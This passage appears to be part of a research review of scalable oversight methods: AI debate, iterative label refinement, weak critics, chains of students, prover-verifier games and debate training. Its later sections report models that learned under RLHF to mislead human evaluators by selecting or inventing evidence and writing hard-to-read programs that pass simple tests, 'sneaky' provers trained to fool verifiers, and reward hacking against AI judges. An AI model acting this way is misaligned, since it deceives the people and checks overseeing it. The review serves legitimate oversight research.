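Debate did much worse in an earlier experiment by Elasky and colleagues. On BigCodeBench, a set of Python programming tasks, the judge's false-positive rate was 90% with debate and 30% when it saw only the solution. A false positive is a program that the judge approved but that failed the benchmark's tests.

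They blame mistakes in the benchmark. One task, for example, asked for a series of dates that included both the first and the last day. For 1 to 10 January, that is ten dates, but the test required nine. Both debaters wrote programs that gave ten, the judge approved them, and the test marked them wrong. A later review, mostly by models, found possible faults in 646 of the 1,140 tasks. This makes the explanation plausible, but new debates on the corrected tasks would test it better.

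Mathematics problems scored only by their final answer caused a related difficulty. In one pilot debate, the critic accepted a crucial step without proving it, and the final number was still correct. Scoring by the answer key would count the critic's approval as a success, although the critic had not really checked the solution. Elasky and colleagues therefore limited their main experiments to programming problems and puzzles, so their results do not show whether a critic helps with research plans or other work that is hard to score.

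### Comparing the results, and newer judges

In settings where nothing was hidden from the judge, Elasky and colleagues found large gains, while Kenton and colleagues found almost none. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but the critic's freedom to agree probably explains part of the difference. If a critic can choose whether to object, its decision to object is itself evidence that the answer is wrong, whereas if a debater has to oppose every answer, the judge has to rely on the arguments.

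Debate failed in much the same way in both studies. Like the gpt-oss judge, the judges in Kenton and colleagues' study often ignored a flaw that the honest debater had pointed out. Both results suggest training judges to evaluate arguments, as Kenton and colleagues recommend. They suspect that ordinary training prepares models better for answering questions than for judging debates.

The October 2026 study *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also had newer models judge its debates. The debaters had to defend assigned claims, so this test is closer to the work of Kenton and colleagues than to a replication of the proposer-critic experiment. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% before the debate to 90% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. The rise is barely statistically significant (p = 0.044), and the fall is not significant. With more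 than 40 experiments on model judges, a few results this strong would be likely by chance.

These two judges also had less room to improve than the human participants, who started far less accurate. In other runs, Carro and colleagues gave some judges a mistaken belief about the topic before the debate. Results remained mixed across settings, with accuracy rising significantly in some and falling in others.

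Carro and colleagues tried panels of three to seven model judges that either voted or discussed the debate, but no method significantly improved the group's accuracy. In panels of identical models, judges in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones, even when those with the right answer had been more confident. In panels of different models, minority judges gave up wrong answers more often.

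## Training over several rounds with weak comparisons and critiques

When developers train a model on a weak judge's decisions, approving a wrong answer can affect the answers that the judge sees in the next round, whereas with a fixed model the mistake affects only that one answer.

Before applying RLHF, developers usually train a pretrained model to imitate example answers, a step called *supervised finetuning* (SFT). A common method for RLHF is *direct preference optimization* (DPO). For each pair of compared answers, DPO raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the other, and a built-in penalty keeps the model close to the starting model.

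Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, studied training in which both the example answers and the comparisons are unreliable. They found that DPO then adds little or nothing, and that the same kind of comparisons help more when used to repair the example answers.

### Iterative label refinement

Their method, *iterative label refinement* (ILR), starts with a set of questions and the weak supervisor's answers to them, which serve as training labels. Each round has six steps:

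1. Split the questions and their current labels into two halves.
2. Train one copy of the strong model on each half.
3. Have each copy answer the questions in the half it has not seen.
4. Show the weak supervisor the current label and the new answer to each question, and ask which is better.
5. Replace the label wherever the supervisor prefers the new answer, up to 15% of all labels per round. If there are more candidates than that, take those the supervisor is most confident about.
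6. Train a new model on the updated labels, starting again from the pretrained model.

The split is there because a model tends to repeat mistakes from its training labels. Suppose the label for the coat question is "same price". A copy trained on that label will probably give the same answer, which leaves the supervisor nothing to choose between. A copy trained on the other half might answer "cheaper", and the supervisor might recognise this as better even though it could not work out the answer alone. The new model starts again from the pretrained model, so it inherits only the errors still in the labels.

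Ye and colleagues used open models with 2, 7 and 70 billion parameters. As in the standard weak-to-strong experiment, a small model trained on ground truth for half of the questions labelled the other half. They trained a second copy of the small model to make the comparisons, using pairs that contained a ground-truth answer and a poorer answer from an earlier stage of the first copy's training. The supervisor was therefore trained with ground truth, but it had no ground-truth answers for the questions in the loop.

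The four settings covered three datasets. On GSM8K, the 2-billion-parameter model supervised the 7-billion one, and the 7-billion one supervised the 70-billion one. On BIRD, where a model writes database queries, the 2-billion model supervised the 70-billion one. On SaferPaca, which mixes ordinary instructions with unsafe requests that the model should refuse, the 2-billion model supervised the 7-billion one.

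After SFT alone, the strong model was better than its supervisor in every setting but clearly worse than the same model trained on ground truth. ILR then improved it more than DPO did in all four. These are the results for the smaller pair on GSM8K, with two of the five DPO variants that Ye and colleagues also tried:

| Accuracy on GSM8K (%) | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
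| ILR | 36.5 | 37.4 | 38.5 | 37.9 |
| DPO | 35.9 | 35.2 | 34.6 | 34.1 |
| DPO, comparing new answers with the old labels | 36.3 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 34.8 |
| DPO, adjusted for noisy comparisons | 35.9 | 35.4 | 35.6 | 35.3 |

The methods perform about equally after one round. DPO then loses accuracy with each further round, while ILR makes modest gains of about a point per round until the third. The labels' accuracy approached or passed that of a model trained on ground truth only when Ye and colleagues replaced the weak supervisor with one that always chose the better answer.

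### Why DPO failed

Ye and colleagues blame *overoptimization*, which means training a model to fit the supervisor's preferences beyond the point where they still track quality. They tested this by varying the penalty and the reliability of the comparisons. When the comparisons were always right, DPO worked best with a weak penalty and improved even a model first trained on unreliable labels. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty lowered accuracy, and only a narrow range of stronger penalties improved it.

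But a strong penalty also stops the model from changing much, and the model has to change a lot to unlearn the errors from SFT. ILR avoids this tradeoff because each new model starts from scratch and can end up far from the previous one. After a single round, ILR had moved the model further from its starting point than DPO had.

In the smaller GSM8K setting, DPO worked better when it used only the comparisons the supervisor was most confident about. One round gave 32% accuracy with all the comparisons and 36% with the most confident 15%. Ye and colleagues used the confident comparisons for DPO throughout, so this selection does not explain ILR's lead over DPO.

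The adjusted versions of DPO may have failed because they assume that mistakes are random, such as a rater occasionally clicking the wrong button. A small model's mistakes are systematic, so it tends to repeat them on similar questions. Ye and colleagues did not test RLHF with a separate reward model, which might behave differently from DPO.

### Is it enough to be right more than half the time?

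Ye and colleagues write that the labels will become more accurate "as long as the annotator chooses better responses more than half the time". A short calculation, which is not in their paper, shows that the improvement also depends on how good the new answers are.

Suppose the old labels are right with probability q and the new answers with probability p, independently of each other. If both are right or both are wrong, the supervisor's choice does not affect accuracy. If exactly one is right, the supervisor picks it with probability c. The labels gain when the old one is wrong, the new one is right and the supervisor chooses correctly. They lose when the old one is right, the new one is wrong and the supervisor chooses incorrectly. So

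change in accuracy = p(1 − q)c − q(1 − p)(1 − c)

The last column shows how reliable the supervisor has to be for accuracy to rise at all.

| Old labels right (q) | New answers right (p) | Supervisor right (c) | Change in accuracy | Supervisor must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.048 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | −0.048 | 69% |
| 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.152 | 31% |

The 50% rule is therefore exact when the new answers are as accurate as the old labels, too strict when they are more accurate, and too lenient when they are less accurate. In the second row, the supervisor is right in 60% of the comparisons where exactly one answer is correct, but only 40% of the replacements that change a label's correctness are improvements, because the old label is the correct answer in most of those comparisons.

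In the experiments, the new answers probably started out better than the labels, since the strong model outperformed its supervisor after SFT. That advantage may not last, because every good replacement makes the labels more accurate and the retrained model may not improve as quickly. If the labels reach 75% accuracy while the new answers stay at 60%, the supervisor has to be right more than two thirds of the time for replacements to improve the labels further.

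The limit of 15% per round helps here. A supervisor that is right in 60% of all comparisons but in 75% of those it is most confident about exceeds the 69% threshold in the second row, as long as only the confident choices count. On GSM8K, Ye and colleagues found that a limit of 5% was too slow and that larger limits made the results less stable. Label accuracy converged to about the same level with any sufficiently large limit, so the limit seems to affect the speed of convergence more than the final accuracy.

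Ye and colleagues also tried replacing 15% of the labels each round without asking the supervisor. The retrained models got worse in all four settings, even though this should improve the labels on average if the new answers are more accurate than the old labels. Ye and colleagues suspect model collapse. Another possible reason is that a model can learn the mistakes of a copy of itself more easily than those of a weaker model. This would fit with what Burns and colleagues found, that students generalize better when the errors in their labels are hard to imitate. In either case, the quality of the next model depends on more than the accuracy of the labels.

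### When the errors are shared

The calculation assumed that the old labels and the new answers go wrong independently, but a model trained on a supervisor's labels picks up some of the supervisor's mistakes. To allow for this, let D be the share of questions on which exactly one of the two is right. Then, with or without independence,

change in accuracy = ½ × [(p − q) + D × (2c − 1)]

The supervisor's contribution is the second term, and it shrinks as D falls. If the labels and the answers are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, D is 0.48, and a supervisor with c = 0.6 adds 4.8 percentage points per round. If the model repeats most of the labels' errors and D is only 0.1, the same supervisor adds 1 point.

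Shared errors also make it harder for the supervisor to compensate for poor new answers. If the new answers are 10 percentage points less accurate than the labels, the supervisor has to be right more than 60% of the time when D is 0.5, and more than 75% of the time when D is 0.2.

A worse problem arises when the supervisor is reliably wrong about some kinds of question. Suppose it picks the right answer 70% of the time on 80% of the questions. The other 20% involve a misconception, such as the belief that equal percentages cancel, and it picks the right answer on those only 20% of the time. Overall, it is still right in 60% of comparisons. Assume also that the labels start out 60% accurate on both kinds of question, that each retrained model is as accurate on each kind as its labels, and that there is no limit on replacements.

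| Round | Ordinary questions (%) | Misconceptions (%) | All questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 70 | 46 | 65 |
| 2 | 78 | 31 | 69 |
| 3 | 85 | 18 | 72 |
| 4 | 90 | 9 | 74 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Overall accuracy rises in every round even though the model loses what it originally knew about a fifth of the questions. Average accuracy alone would not reveal this loss. Over repeated rounds, the model ends up giving whatever answers the supervisor prefers on each kind of question, as it does when a fixed verifier filters its answers.

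Real labels probably won't separate this cleanly, but the supervisor in these experiments could easily have had such blind spots, because copies of the same small model wrote the labels and made the comparisons. A related danger is that the strong model behaves well only where the supervisor can check. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Yang, Shen and colleagues in which strong models satisfied a weak supervisor on prompts within the supervisor's knowledge but remained misaligned on others.

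*SemiSAM-O1* (2026) describes a medical imaging system that repeatedly relabels scans and retrains on the new labels. Early rounds corrected many obvious errors, but the remaining errors tended to be systematic. Accuracy levelled off, so two or three rounds gave the best balance between accuracy and cost. Language models may behave differently, but ILR's gains on GSM8K also stopped after a few rounds.

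Some theory also points to a limit. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* analyses a different kind of refinement, in which the strong model sees weakly labelled examples in its prompt and then writes new labels. The paper assumes that the strong model has learned several "concepts", or ways of responding, and uses the examples to infer which one the task calls for. Because the examples carry the weak model's bias, the inference stays partly wrong however many questions the strong model relabels. Plain training on weak labels has the same problem. An idealised procedure could remove the error by separating the bias from the task, but it may be impractical for tasks such as mathematical reasoning. The result does not apply directly to ILR, because the analysis leaves out the supervisor's comparisons that ILR uses.

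### Hurried people as supervisors

Ye and colleagues also ran two rounds of ILR and DPO with human supervisors. Online workers had one to two minutes to write an answer to each of 1,000 everyday instructions, without looking anything up. Other workers had 30 to 60 seconds to compare two answers. Llama 3 70B was the strong model, and GPT-4o scored the results. ILR could replace at most 10% of the answers per round, or 200 of the 1,000 over both rounds.

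One instruction was to explain what a random forest is. A worker described it as a natural forest that does not appear on maps. The strong model called it a machine learning method that combines many decision trees, and a worker who compared the two answers chose the model's.

ILR improved the model faster than DPO. With a weak penalty, DPO improved quickly at first and then levelled off, and with a strong one it improved slowly. The results looked most like the GSM8K experiments in which the example answers were unreliable but the comparisons were reliable. Ye and colleagues conclude that people can compare everyday answers fairly easily even in a hurry. The study is therefore good evidence that ILR can repair careless human writing, but weak evidence about questions where people cannot tell which answer is better. GPT-4o may also have rewarded model-written answers for being longer and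 more polished, which would favour any method that replaces short human answers with them.

In both rounds, workers preferred the model's answer with at least moderate confidence on more than 20% of the questions, though they did so less often in the second round. Ye and colleagues offer two explanations: the model's answers may have become too complex for people to judge quickly, or they may not have been consistently better than the human ones. A third possibility is that the first round had already replaced the worst human answers, leaving fewer obvious improvements. That would be a sign of success, whereas the first explanation would mean that the supervisors were becoming less able to judge the model's answers. The number of replacements alone is not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

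### A weak critic and a fixed strong model

In ILR, the supervisor chooses between answers, and the calculation above shows how much the result depends on that choice. Jin and colleagues require less of the supervisor by using the weak model as a critic.

The first test used a single refinement round without any training. The strong model was Phi-4, with 14 billion parameters, and the critic was a version with 3.8 billion parameters. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, accuracy rose from 50.5% to 52.0%, a gain of about three questions out of 198. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as formatting rules, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%.

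In another test, Qwen3-1.7B criticised Qwen3-8B's answers to 60 problems from a mathematics competition. The critic could solve only 40% of them itself, but the strong model's accuracy rose from 71.7% to 75.0%. The gain was two problems, so it is weak evidence that the method also works for reasoning models.

The comparison favors the critic because the strong model working alone answers each question only once. It is never given a second pass, with or without a generic request to check its answer. This matters most on IFEval, where rereading the instructions could be enough to notice a broken rule. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* reports that revision without outside feedback often works on tasks with explicit constraints.

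A further experiment suggests that the second pass accounts for much of the gain. Jin and colleagues picked one of several critiques for the same question and used it for all the strong model's answers to that question. A "helpful" critique had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and a "harmful" critique had turned a right answer into a wrong one, so picking them required the answer key. The table shows how often at least one of four final answers was right.

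| At least one of four answers right (%) | GPQA Diamond | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, no second pass | 74.8 | 72.3 |
| A separate critique for each answer | 77.3 | 84.6 |
| One helpful critique for all four | 80.3 | 86.0 |
| One random critique for all four | 72.2 | 83.0 |
| One harmful critique for all four | 68.2 | 81.6 |

On IFEval, even with harmful critiques, the model scored 9.3 points higher after a second pass than without one. The quality of the critique made a smaller difference of 4.4 points.

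On GPQA, a harmful critique lowered the score by 6.6 points compared with no critique. A random critique lowered it by 2.5 points, so part of the loss probably came from using one critique four times, which makes the answers more alike. The remaining loss of about 4 points is the difference between a random critique and a harmful one.

Jin and colleagues also report results for up to 16 answers, where critiques raised the GPQA score from 83.8% to 90.4%. This is weak evidence about supervision because GPQA questions have four options, and 16 random guesses would include the right one 99% of the time. The critiques may have raised the score just by making the model's answers more varied.

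### Training on critiques

The next step is to train the strong model so that it no longer needs the critic. Jin and colleagues call their method *on-policy critique distillation*. "On-policy" means that the model trains on answers it has just written, so the critiques address its current mistakes. A round works as follows:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak critic comments on each answer.
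3. The strong model revises each answer in the light of the comment.
4. A filter keeps the comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment is relevant and useful.
5. For each comment that passes, the strong model runs twice over its original answer, once with the comment in view and once without. Training shifts the word probabilities of the version without the comment towards those of the version with it.
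6. The updated model writes new answers, and the process repeats. Comments from earlier rounds stay in the training set.

The strong model thus produces its own training targets, and the weak model's comments only direct its attention. If the comment is that two percentages apply to different prices, the strong model gives a lower probability to the words "so they cancel" with the comment in its input. The trained model learns to do the same without the comment.

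The critic does not have to judge whether an answer is right, but the filter in the fourth step requires a known correct answer to compare with the revised one. On questions nobody can answer, developers would need another filter, and a weak supervisor that approved wrong revisions would bring back the problem of shared errors. The original filter also accepts comments on answers that were right both before and after revision, so a comment can pass without having helped.

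Developers who have an answer key could also train the model directly on the answers it gets right, without a critic. Jin and colleagues do not report such a run, so their experiments do not show how much the critiques add beyond the information in the filter.

The reasoning test used science questions from GPQA outside the Diamond set, with 129 for training and 121 held out. Qwen3-1.7B critiqued Qwen3-4B, both without assistant training. Average accuracy on the held-out questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% after six epochs (passes through the training questions), then fell to 39.3% after ten. The model answered each held-out question eight times, so the final gain is about 10 correct answers out of 968.

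The headline result comes from the best of ten epochs, chosen on the same questions that measure success, which makes the gain look larger than it is. Jin and colleagues also report that the share of questions with at least one right answer in eight rose from 70.2% to 76.9% by the last epoch, when average accuracy had almost returned to its starting level. In between, the share fell as low as 66.1%, and after four of the ten epochs it was equal to its starting value. With only 121 questions, much of this movement may be noise.

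Training worked better for following instructions. Phi-4's average score on IFEval rose from 61.6% to 68.7% over two passes through 2,500 training examples and was still at that level at the end. This gain is roughly two thirds of what the critic's comments had added when the model could read them, although the critic had received some extra training in the meantime. The difference between the two tasks fits the results with fixed models, where critiques helped much more on IFEval than on GPQA.

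### Models that reward or label themselves

Some methods do without the weak supervisor. Jin and colleagues cite *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan and colleagues, 2024), in which the model being trained also judges its own answers. This makes feedback easy to obtain, and the judge can improve along with the model. But the judge has the same blind spots as the model, so it is a poor source of corrections. Song and colleagues also had models check their own work, and found that the benefit of checking almost disappeared within two or three rounds.

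*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), also cited by Jin and colleagues, relies on internal coherence, or how well a model's answers fit together. This could expose an isolated slip, such as when a model answers that the coat is the same price but also that 20% of 120 is 24, which is a contradiction. It is less clear how coherence could expose a consistent misconception, because a model that treats equal percentages as always cancelling will give consistent answers about coats, wages and populations.

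A small set of questions with known answers can help identify which of a model's own labels are reliable. *DE-Venus* (2026) describes a method called TraPO, which takes a majority vote among the model's answers as the label for each question. It then tracks how often the model gives that answer during training. The method keeps a label if this frequency changes in a similar way to the frequencies for questions with known answers, and the set of trusted labels grows over the rounds. A wrong answer could still pass this test if the model learns it in the same way as a correct one.

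The structure of a problem can also provide better labels. In *Compositional Self-Improvement*, Shin, Chen and colleagues (2026) had models solve the parts of a harder problem, combined the partial answers into a label for the whole, trained on these labels, and moved on to still harder problems. Debate theory also splits claims into parts, but this method has no opponent to look for a faulty part.

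In one task, a very small model had to find a route through a chain of rooms. After learning single rooms, it labelled longer chains by joining its own routes, and the chains grew by one room in each of twelve rounds. A model that started with 99.4% accuracy on single rooms averaged 80.9% on chains of 2 to 13 rooms, while one that started with 79.9% averaged only 19.4%. Most of this gap arises because the accuracies for each room multiply. If errors in different rooms are independent, the first model gets a ten-room route right 94% of the time, and the second 11%.

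Training labels can also be wrong when they are built from correct parts. Shin and colleagues had models add long numbers by adding blocks of digits and writing the results side by side, which fails whenever a digit carries over from one block to the next. Accuracy rose, then fell as these wrong labels accumulated. When they removed every problem with such a carry, the models kept improving and even learned to solve problems of the kind that had been removed.

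This did not happen in a third task, where models had to find the longest run of a repeated symbol in a string. The combined labels never contained a run longer than those in the parts. For runs that crossed the join and were three symbols longer than any run in the parts, accuracy was close to zero, with or without a filter. Filtering out wrong labels therefore does not make up for a lack of correct ones. ILR would have the same problem on any question where the strong model never proposes a correct answer.

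### Chains of students

In the methods described so far, the strong model stays the same size. Burns and colleagues instead trained chains of models in which each student teaches a larger one. This improved results in chess but hardly at all on language tasks. *Trust Functions* also uses such chains on chess puzzles and adds its filter for doubtful labels.

The chain starts with a Qwen3 model of 0.6 billion parameters and ends with one of 14 billion. The table compares the chain with students that learned directly from the smallest model.

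| Chess puzzles solved (%) | 4B student | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest model as teacher, no filter | 27.0 | 33.7 | 38.1 |
| Chain, no filter | 30.1 | 34.2 | 39.1 |
| Smallest model as teacher, filter | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.1 |
| Chain, filter | 36.9 | 40.1 | 48.2 |
| Ground truth | 36.2 | 37.0 | 40.0 |

With the filter, the chain's advantage over direct teaching grows from 1.5 points for the 4-billion-parameter model to 4.1 points for the largest. Without the filter, it shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.0. The filtered chain also beats a single step from a filtered 8-billion-parameter teacher to the 14-billion-parameter student, which reaches 46.1%. So in this experiment the gains build up over the steps, and the filter is responsible for most of them.

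The smallest model solves only 6.9% of the test puzzles, but about 95% of the labels that the filter selects from it are right. This is possible because the pool of puzzles is very large, and the filter can pick out the few that the model gets right. However, training the filter required puzzles with known solutions. Filters trained on one set of questions also worked on other sets in the same format, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess.

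Filtered labels from weak models beat ground truth mostly because of which puzzles the filter selects. The students trained on ground truth learned from the same number of puzzles, but these were chosen at random. When the researchers kept the filter's selection for the 14-billion-parameter student and replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6%, almost the same as the 44.1% it scored with the teacher's moves.

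The filter tends to select easier puzzles, but that doesn't fully explain why it helps. The largest student scored only 35.9% when trained on a random selection with the same mix of difficulty but unfiltered labels, less than with an ordinary random selection. Students seem to benefit from puzzles that a weaker model can already solve, with labels that are nearly all correct.

All the models scored 0% on this test before training, so some of the improvement may come from learning to give moves in the required form. The ground-truth score is also not a true ceiling for the student, since a different choice of puzzles can produce a higher one. A performance gap recovered above 100% would therefore not mean that weak supervision is better than knowing the answers.

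## Training on signals produced by debate

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to argue against the strong model, which the training methods described so far lack. Researchers have used debate to help a weak supervisor label training data, and have also trained the debaters to win.

### Weak models that learn from debates

Lang, Huang and Li (2025), in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, added debate to the standard weak-to-strong experiment. The task is to decide whether a proposed answer to a question is correct:

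1. Two copies of the strong model, Qwen-14B, debate the answer for three turns. One argues that it is correct, the other argues that it is not and lists flaws in the first argument, and the first replies.
2. The weak model, Qwen-7B, trains on half of the data, with the transcript attached to each question and with ground-truth labels. Four copies do this, each with debates generated from a different random seed.
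3. The four copies label the other half of the data, and the average of their predictions becomes the training label.
4. A fresh Qwen-14B, the student, trains on these labels.

The four datasets cover science questions (SciQ), yes/no questions (BoolQ), common-sense questions about short passages (CosmosQA) and preferences between assistant replies (AnthropicHH). The two baselines in the table are consultancy and *market-making*. In market-making, the strong model argues against whichever answer the weak model chose.

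| Accuracy (%) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA | AnthropicHH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, no arguments | 90.0 | 86.0 | 87.5 | 48.8 |
| Student, ordinary weak labels | 91.5 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, consultancy | 91.5 | 87.8 | 88.3 | 49.3 |
| Student, market-making | 91.6 | 87.6 | 88.2 | 49.5 |
| Student, debate, one weak model | 91.7 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 49.5 |
| Student, debate, four weak models | 92.6 | 88.7 | 88.8 | 50.2 |
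| Strong model, ground truth | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.8 | 50.8 |

Compared with ordinary weak labels, the full method raised PGR from 44% to 76% on SciQ, from 51% to 69% on BoolQ, from 30% to 57% on CosmosQA and from 35% to 70% on AnthropicHH. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 to 1.1 points, which looks large as PGR because the weak model and the ceiling were 2 to 4 points apart.

The AnthropicHH result means very little. Its PGR of 70% is a gain of 1.4 points in a range from 48.8% to 50.8%. Guessing would give about 50%, so even the model trained on ground truth had learned almost nothing about the task. The other three results are more informative but still uncertain. With 2,000 test examples, for instance, an accuracy near 92% has a standard error of about 0.6 points.

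Most of the gain also depends on having four weak models. With only one, debate improved on ordinary weak labels by 0.2 points on each of the first three datasets. Four weak models that all read the same debates did barely better than one, so the variety of the debates seems to matter more than the averaging. Lang and colleagues do not specify whether the consultancy and market-making students also learned from four weak models. If those students did not, the comparison is biased towards debate. Consultancy and market-making also lasted only one turn. Accuracy fell steadily when debates ran past three turns on the two datasets where the researchers varied the length.

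The weak models learned to use the debates by training on ground-truth labels for questions from the same datasets as the ones they later labelled. A human supervisor would have to practise on questions with known answers and then judge harder ones. The experiment also ran for only one round and did not use the improved student as a debater in a second, so the results do not show whether the gains would build up.

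### An untrained judge labels the data

*Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (Sang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) had earlier tested a simpler design on SciQ. The weak model, a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, received no training on the task. It read the final arguments of two 7-billion-parameter debaters and decided whether the proposed answer was correct. Its verdicts were used as training labels for a 7-billion-parameter student.

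| Help for the weak model | Weak labels correct (%) | Student's accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.6 | 82.6 |
| One round of debate | 64.2 | 81.9 |
| Two rounds | 66.2 | 82.2 |
| Three rounds | 66.7 | 82.2 |
| Background knowledge | 74.9 | 84.8 |

Debate made the labels slightly worse. In one example, the question was what organic chemistry studies, and the proposed answer was "hydrogen". The weak model rejected this answer when working alone, but accepted it after one debater pointed out that hydrogen is common in living things, even though the other had correctly explained that organic chemistry studies compounds containing carbon.

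Sang and colleagues suggest that the debaters, which had no assistant training, followed instructions poorly and that the long prompts confused the small judge. They also suggest that debate suits subjective questions better than factual ones. This second explanation is less convincing, because the theory of debate is about questions with right answers, and debate helped on the same dataset when Lang and colleagues trained larger weak models to use it.

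In the last row of the table, the strong model supplied background knowledge about the question without arguing for an answer. This helped much more than debate did, but it relies on the strong model being honest. It also shows that little of an improvement in the labels may reach the student, since the labels became 7.3 points more accurate but the student became only 2.2 points more accurate.

### Training models to win debates

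In both experiments the debaters stayed fixed. The original proposal was to train them, and OpenAI suggested doing this through self-play, as the Go program AlphaGo Zero learned by playing against itself. Anthropic (2023) described an early attempt in which the judge was also trained, on questions with known answers. The judge evaluated the whole exchange without having to focus on a single disputed point. Anthropic expected this to be less brittle but to make some questions extremely resource-intensive to resolve.

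*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, by Arnesen, Rein and Michael, reports that an earlier attempt at debate training did not significantly improve judge accuracy. In the paper's own experiment, debaters argued about QuALITY stories that the judge could not see. The debater was an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama-3, and the judge was GPT-4-Turbo, finetuned on people's verdicts in earlier debates. The judge was thus the more capable model, and its only disadvantage was that it could not read the story.

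Training started with imitation of existing debates and continued with self-play:

1. Two copies of the debater argue for different answers, with two speeches each.
2. Whenever it is the turn of the copy in training, it writes two versions of its speech, and the debate continues separately from each.
3. The judge gives its confidence in each side at the end. A speech's reward is the judge's average confidence in that side over the debates that followed from it.
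4. A modified form of DPO makes the speech with the higher reward more likely. Ordinary DPO uses only which speech was better, while this version also uses by how much.

They did this twice, each time adding about 7,500 pairs of speeches and restarting from the imitation-trained model to train on all the pairs so far. The final debater won 67% of its debates against other versions, compared with 31% for the imitation-trained one. When two copies of the final debater faced each other, the judge was 4 percentage points more accurate than with the imitation-trained debaters. Training a consultant made it more convincing but did not make the judge more accurate.

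The 4-point gain is modest and probably less certain than the reported significance (p < 10⁻⁶) suggests. The test used 433 questions, so 4 points is about 17 questions. Even if the verdict had improved on those 17 and stayed the same on all the others, a simple test that counts each question once would give a p-value above 10⁻⁵.

Averaged over all the versions tested, the judge was right 77% of the time with debate and 68% with a single consultant. With double consultancy, where neither side saw the other's arguments, the judge was right 75% of the time. Most of debate's advantage therefore came from the judge hearing both sides. The judge was just as accurate when the debaters didn't reply to each other.

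Having an opponent may matter more during training than during judging. After training, debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as before, whereas consultants tended to quote less and repeat themselves. The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they had not trained with, an untrained GPT-4o. Their win rates with this judge had a correlation of 0.98 with their win rates with the original judge, compared with 0.51 for consultants. The consultants had apparently learned partly what appealed to one particular judge.

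### Training for approval without an opponent

The danger is greater when the judge is a person and the model learns to win approval. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained one model to answer QuALITY questions with supporting arguments and another to write programs, using rewards meant to approximate human judgement. The program-writing model's reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, because human evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

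After training, the share of the models' outputs that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. When training used one of the two reward models, people's acceptance of wrong answers rose from 41% to 65% on reading questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. For programs, the equivalent rate rose by 18 points.

Without being instructed to deceive, the models learned to select or invent evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read but passed simple tests. The evaluators had three minutes per reading question and ten per program, so the results apply mainly to people working under time pressure. The study did not include debate, but it shows that a judge accurate on a model's original answers may be much less accurate once the model has trained to win its approval.

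### Retraining the judge

A judge could keep up by learning from the model's latest tricks. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tested this on school mathematics. A large model, the *prover*, writes solutions, and a small one, the *verifier*, scores how likely they are to be correct. In most of the experiments the verifier had between a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power in pretraining. Each round has two phases:

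1. The verifier learns to tell right solutions from wrong ones, using ground truth and solutions from all earlier provers.
2. The prover then trains in two roles. In the "helpful" role, it earns a reward for solutions that are correct and convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns one for solutions that are wrong and convince the verifier.

Both models start each round from their original parameters, so only the verifier's collection of examples carries over. In later rounds, sneaky provers needed more and more training to find convincing wrong solutions. After the first round, none of the separately trained sneaky provers succeeded within the allowed training time against verifiers with a hundredth of the prover's computing power.

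Kirchner and colleagues also gave people 45 seconds to check each solution. As a prover trained only for correctness, its solutions became long and eventually almost unintelligible, and people judged them less accurately. The helpful prover's solutions became more accurate and stayed as easy to judge as the original model's. But it solved fewer problems than the prover trained only for correctness, a gap the researchers call a *legibility tax*.

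Training became unstable when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's computing power. A verifier the same size as the prover did not become more robust, perhaps because the sneaky prover could predict its mistakes more easily. Kirchner and colleagues warn that poorly chosen training settings might also explain these failures.

The verifier sees one solution at a time, so this is closer to consultancy than to debate. Both phases also need ground truth, and so does recent training for multi-agent debate. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trains one model to solve problems alone and to choose between conflicting answers, using known answers to assign rewards. *Beyond Solo and Consistency* (2026) trains a system to choose which messages agents pass on. It rewards a message that leads an agent from a wrong answer to a right one and penalizes the opposite change equally.

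### Reinforcement learning against a frozen judge

The most direct test of debate as a training signal comes from Google DeepMind. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose parameters never changed. RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's verdicts replace human ones. The researchers used ground truth only to measure the results of debate training:

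1. Alice writes a solution.
2. Bob, the same model with a different prompt, writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether Alice's final answer is correct.
4. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest. If six votes go to Alice, she gets 0.75 and he gets 0.25.
5. Training uses both rewards to update the shared model.

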